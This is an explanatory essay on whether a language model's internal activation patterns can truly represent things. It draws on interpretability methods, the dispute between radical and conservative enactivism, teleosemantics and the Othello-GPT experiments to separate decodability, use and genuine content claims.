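# Natural and Sociocultural Standards for Saying That Language Models Represent

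## What is being claimed when part of a language model is said to represent something?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often report that one direction inside a language model represents the truth of a sentence, or that another represents the position of a city on the globe. A claim that a given internal state represents a given thing is called a content ascription. Philosophers of mind have long debated what makes such claims correct when the internal states belong to animals and people. Some hold that a state can be about something purely through its causes, its function or its structure. Others hold that nothing can be about anything, in the sense that allows for truth and error, without social practices that have shared norms. Little published work applies this dispute to interpretability, so most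 of its consequences for language models still have to be inferred.

### From tokens to activations

A language model is a network of simple numerical operations whose strengths, called weights, are set during training. For most of its training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output, change from one sentence to the next.

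The dominant design is the transformer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in a long survey of the field. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage "bank" gets the same vector whether the text concerns rivers or loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. If h stands for the vectors as they enter a layer, the layer computes, leaving aside a rescaling step,

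h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. The attention step moves information between positions: for each token it works out how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds a weighted mixture of what their vectors hold. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Because every layer works by addition, the vectors form a running sum, the residual stream, and later components can read from it what earlier ones wrote. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

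To continue the sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a language model has to predict the verb from the vector at "cabinet". But whether the verb should be "is" or "are" depends on "keys", three words back, so something about "keys" must reach the vector at "cabinet". Interpretability researchers want to know what it is and where it is located.

The most obvious candidate for a representation is a single neuron. Barez and colleagues imagine one that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue-related words when a researcher changes its value. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to directions, which combine many neurons. A direction is a fixed vector φ, and its strength in a given activation h is the product φ·h, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding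 the results. In the broadest usage, a feature is any neuron, direction or similar element that researchers treat as one unit. The idea that models store concepts along directions is a hypothesis with known exceptions, and the survey recommends treating it as a useful approximation.

Researchers use several tools to find and study features. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature-attribution method, which is different from a content ascription despite the similar name, assigns shares of an output to input tokens or internal features.

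A researcher using a probe picks the property beforehand. With a sparse autoencoder, a person or an automated pipeline labels a dictionary element afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing a description. Either way, the label comes from outside the model. It may also be unwarranted, because automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

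### Vehicle, content and covariation

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for or are about other entities. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. In Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, the vehicle is the physical state that has the causal effects, and the content is what the vehicle is about. In a language model, the vehicle would be an activation pattern.

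A map is an everyday example. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, which brings the distinction between vehicle and content to interpretability, treats the lines on the paper as the vehicle and the territory as the content. It is better to take the content to be a condition, the way the land would have to be for the map to be accurate, because a map may show a bridge where there is none. The territory then contains no bridge to serve as the content, but the map still has a content, which the land fails to match.

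Covariation is a statistical or lawful relation between two states, and it has no correctness conditions of its own. For example, a tree usually adds one ring a year, so the number of rings covaries with the tree's age, and a forester can infer the age from the rings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* considers a season so bad that a tree adds no ring. If this happens once to a tree that lives twelve years, its stump has eleven rings. A forester who concludes that the tree lived eleven years has made a mistake, but nothing in the wood is incorrect, because all that failed is a regularity the forester relied on.

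Egan quotes Fred Dretske's argument for why the possibility of error matters so much. Dretske, who built one of the best-known theories of content on information, held that a system's power to get things right amounts to something close to meaning only if the system can also get things wrong. If a state counted as correct whatever happened, nobody would learn anything from its being correct.

The map, however, can represent a place correctly or incorrectly only because cartographers and readers share conventions about scale and symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of meaning derived and gives the percent sign and the red octagon of the stop sign as examples. Causal theories of content assume that thoughts have underived meaning, which doesn't depend on such conventions. The rings and the map therefore show the difference between covariation and content, but they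 don't show whether anything can have underived content.

### Grammatical number and latitude

The same distinctions apply to two cases inside a language model. In the first, an activation pattern tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner (2026) work through this example in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, and experiments support it. In the second, treated here as a hypothetical contrast, an activation pattern tracks the latitude of a city that the text mentions.

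Grammatical number exists within language. "Keys" is plural and takes "are" because English speakers mark number and correct those who get it wrong. Without that practice, there would be no fact for the pattern to track. Latitude belongs to the world outside the text. People chose the unit and the zero line, but Oslo would be where it is even if nobody had ever written about it. A language model trained on text alone encounters both properties through words. For number, the words themselves are the subject matter, while for latitude they are reports about something else by people who had maps and instruments.

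### Three strengths of claim

A researcher who says that an activation pattern represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject is claiming at least that the number can be decoded from the pattern. This means that a probe can use the pattern to predict whether the subject is singular or plural in sentences it wasn't trained on. Decodability is only covariation, so the information may be in the activations without affecting anything the model does.

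A use claim adds that the model relies on the information. To test this, researchers remove from the activations whatever distinguishes singular from plural, changing as little else as they can. If the model's verbs then stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using the information. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022 and found that erasing number-related information impaired subject–verb agreement. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two claims with refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude only that refusal is decodable there, not that the model represents it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may make a causal claim, limited to the conditions tested.

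They add a higher rung for counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activations had been different. These require more evidence than claims about ordinary interventions, but they don't establish error, because we can know exactly what a different pattern of activations would have caused without knowing that the actual pattern was mistaken.

A content claim is the further claim that the pattern is about the number of the subject, so that a "plural" pattern is false when the subject is singular. Millière and Buckner say explicitly that passing both the decoding and intervention tests does not establish this. Suppose a model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and a probe classifies the activation pattern as plural. When the experimenter shifts the pattern towards singular, the model continues with "is". Given a theory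 that supplies a standard of correctness, Millière and Buckner count a result like this as defeasible evidence that the model had misrepresented the number of the subject.

Without the theory, another description fits the same data. Perhaps the pattern covaries with the presence of a nearby plural noun. "Cabinets" was such a noun, and the pattern affected the verb in its usual way, so on this description nothing inside the model was false. The output violated the English norm of agreement, but a fault in the output does not make an earlier link in the causal chain false, just as a misprint does not make the worn piece of type false. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty using frogs. If flies, and occasionally bees, set off a neural state in a frog, one may say that the state means "fly" and is sometimes wrong, or that it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong.

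Latitude shows the same problem more clearly. Suppose a probe can read roughly the right latitude from the vector at "Oslo", and intervening on that vector changes the model's answers about which of two cities is further north. Both weaker claims then hold. But latitude is correlated with climate and with what people tend to write about cold places. Quito is almost on the equator but is cool because it is high in the Andes. If the pattern for Quito resembles that of a city much further from the equator, it could be misrepresenting latitude or correctly representing temperature. More accurate decoding alone will not settle which. Interventions may show which of the two the model's later computations use, but we would still need a reason to think that this use determines what the pattern represents.

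### What the field means by "feature"

Recent definitions of "feature" differ on whether a feature is a vehicle (what does the representing) or a content (what is represented). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and how such units relate to human concepts is a further question. Other papers use the word for content. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), features are human-interpretable properties that activations encode.

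Older papers switch between the two senses of "feature" without saying so. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a 2020 paper on image models by Olah and colleagues. They write that "features are connected by weights", which treats features as parts of the network, but also that certain neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which treats them as parts of the dog. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the confusion hides two separate research questions: which contents models have learned to represent, and which internal states carry them.

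If a unit labeled "coffee" activates on the word "coffin", the unit may be about coffee and have misfired, or the label may be wrong and the unit may respond to the letters that the two words share. Defining features as autoencoder units doesn't determine which explanation is correct.

The definitions also differ in strength. Joshi and colleagues cautiously define a feature as "simply a subspace", a geometric part of the space of representations, and leave it to further evidence whether the feature means anything. The definitions above use the verbs "correspond" and "encode", which fit a decodability claim, a use claim or a content claim equally well. Barez and colleagues first use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Within a page, they give a stronger formal definition, which requires a geometric structure whose activation predicts the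 presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. This amounts to decodability plus use. None of these definitions includes a condition under which a feature would be wrong.

Williams and colleagues think that interpretability researchers do mean to make content claims when they say "represents", and are not just using the word as shorthand. They grant that machine-learning papers often call any intermediate activation pattern a representation, but presume that researchers chose the word because they take these patterns to have the function of encoding information that the system can exploit. Some of the field's language supports this. When Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a probe could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true, they described their work as extracting the model's "internal belief". Beliefs can be false, so that is a content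 claim, and the evidence for it was decoding. Other researchers, including Joshi and colleagues, plainly intend less, so readers can't tell from the word alone which claim an author is making.

Most researchers accept, in outline, the tests for decodability and use. The content claim has no agreed test, because philosophers disagree about what content is. Enactivists, who explain cognition through the activity of a living body in its surroundings, are divided on the question. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin call their own version of enactivism radical, and call enactivists who still grant content to basic cognition "conservative". They argue that covariation does not amount to content (the "hard problem of content") and that content arises only with sociocultural practices. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that the satisfactory naturalistic theories never relied on covariation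 alone.

Under the conservative standard, an internal state of a language model would count as a representation only if it had natural content, meaning content that comes from information, function or structure without help from language or social practice. Under the radical standard, nothing would have content without suitable sociocultural practices. This leaves room for a sociocultural standard, under which public practices with shared norms of correctness determine what a state is about. Which of these standards must a researcher meet before saying that an activation pattern is wrong about the subject of a sentence, or about where Quito is?

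## Why do radical and conservative enactivists disagree about natural content?

Enactivism began as an alternative to cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation over internal symbols that stand for things in the world. As van den Herik (2014) describes cognitivism in *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough*, the senses deliver input to a central processor, which works on symbols and then directs the muscles. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed the alternative in 1991, holding that perception consists in perceptually guided action and that cognitive structures grow out of recurring patterns of sensing and moving. To explain how a fielder runs to catch a ball, an enactivist describes a loop in which each step changes what she sees and what she sees changes how she runs.

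The loop alone doesn't settle whether anything inside the fielder has content. One enactivist could say that her brain represents the ball in a way suited to running and catching, while another could say that describing the loop leaves nothing for a representation to explain.

### Who counts as conservative

In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin reject representational and computational accounts of basic cognition altogether, and they classify any account that keeps some part of these as conservative. The abstract of their earlier book, *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), already contrasted their view with its "conservative cousins". Thompson (2018) explains in his review of *Evolving Enactivism* that basic cognition covers all cognitive activity except what involves public language and cultural symbol systems, so it includes much of what adult humans do. Hutto and Myin accept that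 content exists. They think people who have mastered a language make true and false claims, but frogs and newborn babies don't.

Hutto and Myin apply their label "conservative" to Andy Clark, who gives the body a large role in cognition but also holds that the brain uses inner models to predict its sensory input. According to Roberts's (2013) review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they also criticise Alva Noë's theory that perceivers implicitly know how their sensations will change as they move, because they think it makes perceiving too intellectual. Noë has replied that he doubts their more radical alternative can succeed. Yet Hutto and Myin cite Noë approvingly when they object to Clark's inner models, so the people they criticise do not all share one position.

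Thompson, one of the founders of enactivism, rejects the division between radical and conservative enactivists. He uses "enactivism" for a specific research programme that starts from how living things produce and maintain themselves. This programme does without inner representations but still grants content to basic cognition, so neither label fits it. Several of the best-known defenders of natural content, including Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, are not enactivists, but their theories matter here because a conservative enactivist needs some such theory to be true.

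### The hard problem of content

Miłkowski complains that Hutto and Myin never define the hard problem of content explicitly. Reconstructed step by step, their argument is roughly this:

1. Naturalists may explain content only with what the sciences already recognise, and the only information the sciences recognise is covariation.
2. Covariation has no correctness conditions.
3. Content requires correctness conditions.
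4. Therefore naturalists must find correctness conditions somewhere other than in information, or give up natural content.

The restriction to scientific resources comes from Hutto and Myin's Muggle constraint, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It* (Neumann, 2023) quotes their version, which requires an explanation to appeal only to things that are "wholly nonmagical in character". Someone who explains a frog's perception by saying that its eyes pick up a message about flies has assumed the content that needed explaining. Roberts notes one alternative, treating content as a natural property that nothing more basic explains, but this abandons the attempt to explain it.

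The conclusion only offers a choice. To establish radical enactivism, Hutto and Myin must also show that nothing else in nature, apart from sociocultural practice, provides correctness conditions.

Few people dispute that covariation has no content. Miłkowski, who rejects much of the rest of the argument, agrees for a formal reason. Covariation is symmetrical, so if smoke covaries with fire, fire covaries with smoke. Representation doesn't have to be symmetrical, since a portrait represents its sitter but not the other way round. Covariation also requires both of its terms to exist, while people can think about things that don't exist. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, give the example of wanting to meet Santa Claus.

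Thompson questions the premise that content requires correctness conditions. Phenomenologists, who study experience as the subject lives through it, include in the content of perception how an object appears to someone. A narrow ledge may stand out to a climber as a foothold but not stand out to anyone else. Thompson thinks such content can be subject to norms without being accurate or inaccurate in the way a representation is. The disagreement is partly about the word "content", which Hutto and Myin define by correctness conditions. But there is also a substantive question about whether we can fully describe the climber's perception by naming the ledge, without saying how it appears to her. Hutto and Myin accept that things can look or feel a certain way to a creature, but deny that this gives its experience content.

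The weakest premise is that covariation is the only scientifically respectable kind of information. Miłkowski describes two others. One is structural similarity, which lets someone use a model to reason about something they can't currently perceive. Similarity, at least as people judge it, is not covariation, because covariation is symmetrical and people judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. The other is control information, which goes back to the cybernetics pioneer Donald MacKay, who analysed the meaning of a message through the change it makes in what the receiver is ready to do. A lamp that goes out when a stereo is switched off has only two states but may affect many of the owner's later choices, while a computer display has thousands of possible states but makes no difference to a blind person without a screen reader.

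Miłkowski doesn't claim that either kind of information amounts to content. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so a similarity can be good or bad only once something fixes which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the world. He proposes to settle this by looking at how a system uses the information. Control information also needs a further standard, because a change in readiness to act is right or wrong only relative to what the system ought to do. In the later version of their argument, Hutto and Myin similarly say that structural correspondences are plentiful in nature and have no built-in norms. The premise is therefore false as it stands, but correcting it doesn't rescue natural content, because the correctness conditions still need a source. Most naturalists look to biological function for one.

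### Dretske, Millikan and the frog

A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by doing so. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has this function, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that use functions of this kind to explain content. Its supporters hope that an internal state can keep its content when it fails to match the world, just as a heart keeps its function when it fails to pump.

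Dretske's definition of 1986, which Miłkowski quotes, shows how this could work. Let d be part of an animal and w something in its surroundings. Then d's being in state G means that w is F if

- d has the function of indicating the condition of w, and
- d performs this function partly by indicating, through being in state G, that w is F.

Suppose that d is a group of cells in a frog's visual system with the function of indicating flies, G is their firing, and w is the space in front of the frog. Indication in Dretske's sense cannot be false, because if there is no fly, the cells don't indicate one. But they still have the function of indicating flies, so their firing still means, falsely, that a fly is there.

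In later work, Dretske held that functions can come from learning as well as evolution. If an internal state reliably accompanies food, and an animal learns through reward to act on that state, the state acquires the function of indicating food. On this account, an animal's internal states can acquire the function of indicating things its ancestors never met.

Millikan puts more weight on the consumer of a state, the mechanism that uses it. The frog's firing cells guide its tongue and ultimately feed it. Roughly, the content of their firing is whatever condition had to hold in the past for these mechanisms to succeed in the way that explains why frogs still have them. Miłkowski points out that Millikan doesn't start from covariation. On her view, if states of the visual system covary with prey, they do so because the frog uses them successfully.

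Suppose an experimenter rolls a small lead pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. If the content depends on what the cells respond to, their firing may mean that something small, dark and moving is there, which is correct. If the content depends on what the frog's feeding mechanisms need, the firing means that food is there, which is incorrect. Teleosemanticists have to say which content the firing has, and Hutto and Myin doubt that biology can settle this.

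### Directedness without content

They take this objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In a pond where nearly all small, dark, moving things were flies, frogs that represented their prey as flies would have caught the same prey as frogs that represented it as moving dots, so natural selection could not have favoured one kind of frog over the other. Thompson quotes Fodor's remark that "Darwin cares how many flies you eat" but not the description you eat them under.

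Goode and Griffiths responded in 1995 that these descriptions do not compete. The frog's state could have a combined content that includes being small, dark, moving, nutritious and a fly. Hutto and Myin reply that even if some such method gives every state a definite content, the content comes from evolutionary history. It may help explain why frogs have this mechanism, but not how the mechanism produces a particular snap.

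Their more basic objection is that biological function doesn't provide norms of truth or accuracy. They accept that it provides norms by which an animal's response can succeed or fail. But a heart that stops pumping also fails to do what it should, and that failure doesn't make it false. This objection applies even if the frog's content is determinate.

A defender of teleosemantics can answer that the frog's state differs from a heart. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its eyes, nerves and tongue may all be working properly. The snap fails because of something about the object, so the standard it fails to meet concerns a match between the animal and the world, which is much closer to accuracy. Hutto and Myin accept much of this, including that correspondences between an organism and its environment explain why its behaviour succeeds more often than it would by chance. But they do not think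 that calling a failed correspondence a false representation explains anything further.

Hutto and Myin propose replacing teleosemantics with teleosemiotics, which keeps the evolutionary explanation but drops the content. On their view, a frog's response has a target because its ancestors' success in catching flies explains why frogs respond as they do. But nothing in the frog represents the target as a fly, as food or as anything else, so the response can't be true or false. Philosophers call the directedness of mental states "intentionality", and Hutto and Myin call this contentless form Ur-intentionality. *The natural origins of content* (Hutto and Satne, 2015) argues that philosophers should stop assuming that all intentionality involves content.

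Hutto and Myin's favourite example is the cricket. A female finds a male by following his song, and her auditory system responds specifically to the tone and rhythm of her own species' song. Her movement changes the sound that reaches her, which changes how she moves next. Hutto and Myin say that she reaches the male through this continuous interaction, without any internal knowledge of where he is.

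Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, raised the harder case of birdsong in a discussion with Hutto and Myin. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then not sing for months. It sings badly at first and gradually improves until its song matches the one it heard. Deafened birds never produce the correct song. Some neurons respond to recordings of the adult's song before the young bird can sing it. Thomson concludes that the bird's brain stores a representation of the song and measures how much the bird's attempts differ from it.

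Myin replied that listening to the adult changes the structure of the young bird's brain, and that these changes affect how it later learns to sing. He thinks systematic covariation or structural correspondence is enough to explain this. The changes are specific to one song, but he denies that they specify the song or have any content about it. Thomson answered that systematic covariation is information, and that information with the function of guiding behaviour is enough for representation.

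The mention of function matters because the error signal alone doesn't show that the stored pattern can be wrong. When a young bird's attempt doesn't match the pattern, the attempt needs correcting, and the pattern stays as it is. We could call the pattern itself inaccurate only if it ought to match the adult's song. A teleosemanticist can say that it ought to, because its function is to copy that song. Hutto and Myin would then repeat that failing to perform a function is not the same as being false. Soutif and Márquez argue in *Sobre Ur-intencionalidade* that removing content from teleosemantics, as Hutto and Myin do, leaves out significant features of basic cognition.

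### The conservative replies

Miłkowski thinks the hard problem was solved decades ago by theories that add something to covariation. Dretske adds function, and Fodor adds a condition about what would happen in other circumstances. On Fodor's theory, bees may sometimes set off the frog's fly-detecting state, but only because flies do, and flies would set it off even if bees didn't. This asymmetry is supposed to make the state about flies, and so false when a bee causes it. Roberts is surprised that *Radicalizing Enactivism* doesn't discuss this theory in its chapter on naturalised content.

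These theories show how a natural state could have a condition that it sometimes fails to meet. If that was the whole problem, Miłkowski is right that philosophers had a solution long before Hutto and Myin wrote. But he claims only that Dretske's theory solves the problem "at least in principle", and he admits that Dretske's early notion of function was imprecise and that the theory failed to connect content with agency. The theory also doesn't explain why a state that fails to perform its indicating function should count as false, which is what the radicals most want to know.

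Miłkowski also argues that Hutto and Myin hold minds to a stricter standard than language. No one has a complete account of truth for any natural language. Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages, and he repeatedly said that his definition does not apply to natural ones. We can still state the truth conditions of simple English sentences, and vision scientists can state the accuracy conditions of some perceptual states. Miłkowski argues that if incomplete theories are good enough for language, they should be good enough for perception. If they are not good enough for language, then nothing, including radical enactivism, is true or false.

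Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is hard only for naturalists who draw on too few sciences. Their own account of content can use anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences that study social practices. This removes the inconsistency if such practices can produce norms of truth. The reply doesn't show that they can, and both Roberts and Thompson find the positive account underdeveloped.

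Schlicht and Starzak draw on the sciences of perception and behaviour to question a claim enactivists often make, that we directly perceive affordances. An affordance is the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object offers an animal, such as a mug's being easy to grasp. Schlicht and Starzak answer that the brain must first process simpler features such as shape and colour. Some patients with brain damage lose their perception of colour or of movement while the rest of their vision is unaffected, which suggests that the brain handles these features separately. Other affordances require knowledge of what an object is for. To see that a letterbox can be used for posting letters, for example, we must know what it is for, because it may look much like a litter bin. The enactivist claim is compatible with the standard view if it means only that perception feels direct, but it contradicts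 the evidence if it means that the brain does no prior processing.

Behaviour that depends on absent things raises a further difficulty for radicals. A desert ant searches for food along an irregular path and then returns to its nest in a straight line. The nest is out of sight, so it can't trigger the ant's response. Schlicht and Starzak think the best current explanation is an internal state that stands in for the nest. They regard the question as empirical and don't claim to have settled it, but they say that radicals have not given a comparably detailed account of what the brain does.

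Radicals can accept that the ant's brain has a state that depends on its earlier movements and guides it home, because nothing in their view rules out complicated internal processes. Suppose someone picked up the ant, put it down elsewhere, and watched it take the path that would have led home from where it was picked up. A conservative would say that the ant misrepresented the direction of the nest, while a radical would say that its response missed its target. Both would predict the same path, so the experiment would not decide between them unless the conservative's description explained something that the radical's left out.

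Hutto and Myin connect content with language, so experiments on infants who cannot yet speak look like a more direct test. In *Do babies represent?*, Rolla discusses a 1991 study by Baillargeon and DeVos in which infants about three and a half months old watched toy carrots slide behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short carrot would stay below the window, but a tall one should have appeared in it. The infants looked longer when the tall carrot failed to appear, which the experimenters took as evidence that the infants expected hidden objects to continue existing. Rolla accepts that the infants were surprised but explains the surprise by embodied habits and unfulfilled anticipation. His difficulty is to explain what makes an anticipation unfulfilled without giving it a condition that the world could meet or fail to meet.

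The radical view also has trouble explaining perceptual illusions. Most philosophers treat them as misrepresentations. On this view, when a straight stick half under water looks bent, experience misrepresents its shape. Roberts objects that if perception has no correctness conditions, it is hard to see how even an adult could have an illusion. A radical could reply that the mistake lies in a judgement about the stick, but the stick still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight.

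Many of these disagreements stem from different views of how much content requires. Hutto and Myin's 2013 book says that, at its simplest, content exists wherever there are "specified conditions of satisfaction". In 2017 they describe a contentful state as one that takes things to be a certain way, and they explain "take" with the verbs "represent", "claim", "say" and "assert". Schlicht and Starzak think that Hutto and Myin tie content too closely to language. A rotten log may look as if it would bear someone's weight, and a baseball glued to a table may look as if one could throw it. In both cases the perceiver gets something wrong, and Schlicht and Starzak argue that this amounts to content by Hutto and Myin's own 2013 definition. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, similarly complains that the radical approach has no room for a kind of content that is central to cognitive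 science and need not involve beliefs or desires.

The best radical reply is that even the 2013 definition requires *specified* conditions. An action will fail if the log is rotten, but that doesn't show that anything in the perceiver specifies that the log is sound. Similarly, a plant will die if its soil is too dry, but nothing in its roots specifies that the soil is wet. Requiring specified conditions is fair, but it doesn't justify requiring a claim in language. A teleosemanticist who can explain why a state has one correctness condition and not another has met the 2013 requirement. If the radical then insists that only claims have content, the definition rules out natural content regardless of the evidence about animals such as frogs.

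### The two standards

Neither side states its requirement in exactly the following form, but the positions above support these reconstructions.

Under the conservative standard, an internal state counts as a representation only if it has natural content. A state has natural content when information, function, structure or some combination of them gives it a correctness condition without help from language or social practice. The state must also be able to occur when that condition does not hold, in which case it is incorrect.

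Under the radical standard, nothing counts as having content unless suitable sociocultural practices are in place. In these practices, people use public symbols to make claims about how things are, and shared norms determine whether the claims are correct.

The radical standard gives only a necessary condition. It excludes the frog, but where suitable practices exist, it doesn't determine which states have content or what that content is.

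## Can a language model's internal states have natural content?

Philosophers who argue that language models represent things seldom mention enactivism, but most of them rely on theories that a conservative enactivist could accept. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey these theories and draw five conditions from them. To count as a representation, an internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support patterns of reasoning like those we attribute to people, mirror the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models have internal states that meet all five.

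The conditions come from theories that disagree about what makes a state true or false, so a model could meet every condition and still fail the conservative standard, which requires a state that can be incorrect.

There is also an obvious reason for doubt, since a model trained only on text seems to have no way to connect words with the things they refer to. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) retells a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it breaks the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

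### Information and use

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions and argues that they are jointly sufficient for representation. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if

- R carries information about z,
- S can exploit that information,
- exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways that concern z, and
- R plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

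Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. "Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R)

H(z), the entropy of z, is the average surprise at learning its value, and H(z|R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who knows R. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(z) is one bit. An activation pattern that always distinguished them would carry the whole bit, while one that matched the subject 90% of the time, for both singular and plural subjects, would carry about 0.53 bits.

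If the patterns swapped places, so that the one that used to accompany plural subjects always accompanied singular ones, the activations would still carry one bit. Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, regardless of which values go together, so it gives us no reason to call the tenth case an error. That reason would have to come from Yetman's other conditions.

The best-known evidence that a language model meets them comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on millions of game transcripts. Each transcript was a list of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99% of the trained model's moves were legal. Li and colleagues then retrained the model on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of possible games. On ordinary games,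 99.98% of its moves were still legal, which memorised sequences would not explain.

Li and colleagues also trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report an error rate of 1.7%, but they point out that the activations might have stored only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned enough about Othello to reconstruct the board from it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to change the probe's output for a particular square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

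Later tests both strengthened and complicated the result. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear probe, simpler than the ones that had worked for Li and colleagues, could read the board if it classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. When they added a vector that flipped a piece from one side to the other, the predicted moves again fitted the altered board. But late in a game the model often computed its move before it computed the board, most likely because almost every empty square is legal by then. Lin and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that some of the model's legal moves depend on a collection of heuristics alongside its model of the board. In the same year, Vafa and colleagues found that models that do well on existing tests differ in how coherent their internal models are.

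Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT relies on representations. The four conditions seem to hold for much of its play, but they don't require that misrepresentation be possible, as Harding's otherwise similar criteria do. Yetman deliberately leaves this requirement out because a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain why its user succeeds or fails. A driver who uses only highways does as well with a map that is wrong about everything else as with an accurate one, and a driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

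This is a fair point about explanation, but the example works only because we already know the map is wrong about the other streets. We know that because mapmakers' conventions settle what the map shows. The four conditions don't settle what an activation pattern represents. Yetman acknowledges that the paper doesn't explain how models' representations get their content, and stays neutral on whether models represent the world or only features of text.

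Landau and Keren (2026) emphasize this gap in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. As with the frog's flies and bees, covariation doesn't settle what a state is about, and the problem also arises along a single causal chain. When someone sees a dog, their brain activity covaries with the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina. The chain from Oslo's latitude to an activation pattern is much longer. It passes through surveyors, maps, articles and tokens, and the pattern carries some information about every link.

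Yetman answers a similar worry by arguing that a state can carry information about something indirectly. Neurons in the early visual cortex respond to patterns on the retina, but the brain processes the information they carry as information about objects. This is a sensible description of vision, but its justification depends on an idea of what the visual system is for, and the four conditions don't include any such purpose.

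### Does training give internal states a function?

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the vectors inside a model trained on text can be about dogs or rainstorms, and not only about patterns in language. They think a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system persist or reproduce. They stress that a system could meet both conditions without having a mind or understanding language.

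They think a language model can meet the information condition because people write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, from books and instruments. On this view, the octopus is connected to coconuts through the islanders' messages. Williams sees a difficulty, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false.

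Whether training selects anything is a harder question. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, its error, or loss, is L = −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The algorithm that adjusts the weights, gradient descent, changes every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Natural selection needs a population of variants, some of which leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network. The closer comparison is with an animal that learns from reward. Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can give a state a function just as natural selection can.

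The account fits grammatical number fairly well. Suppose that early in training some weights happened to carry the number of the subject forward to the verb. Those weights would reduce the loss on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", so the training algorithm would strengthen them. The pattern in the finished model would then exist partly because earlier patterns of its kind carried information about number. This is an inference from the general theory, and confirming it would require studying the model at successive stages of training. Some patterns may be by-products, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping.

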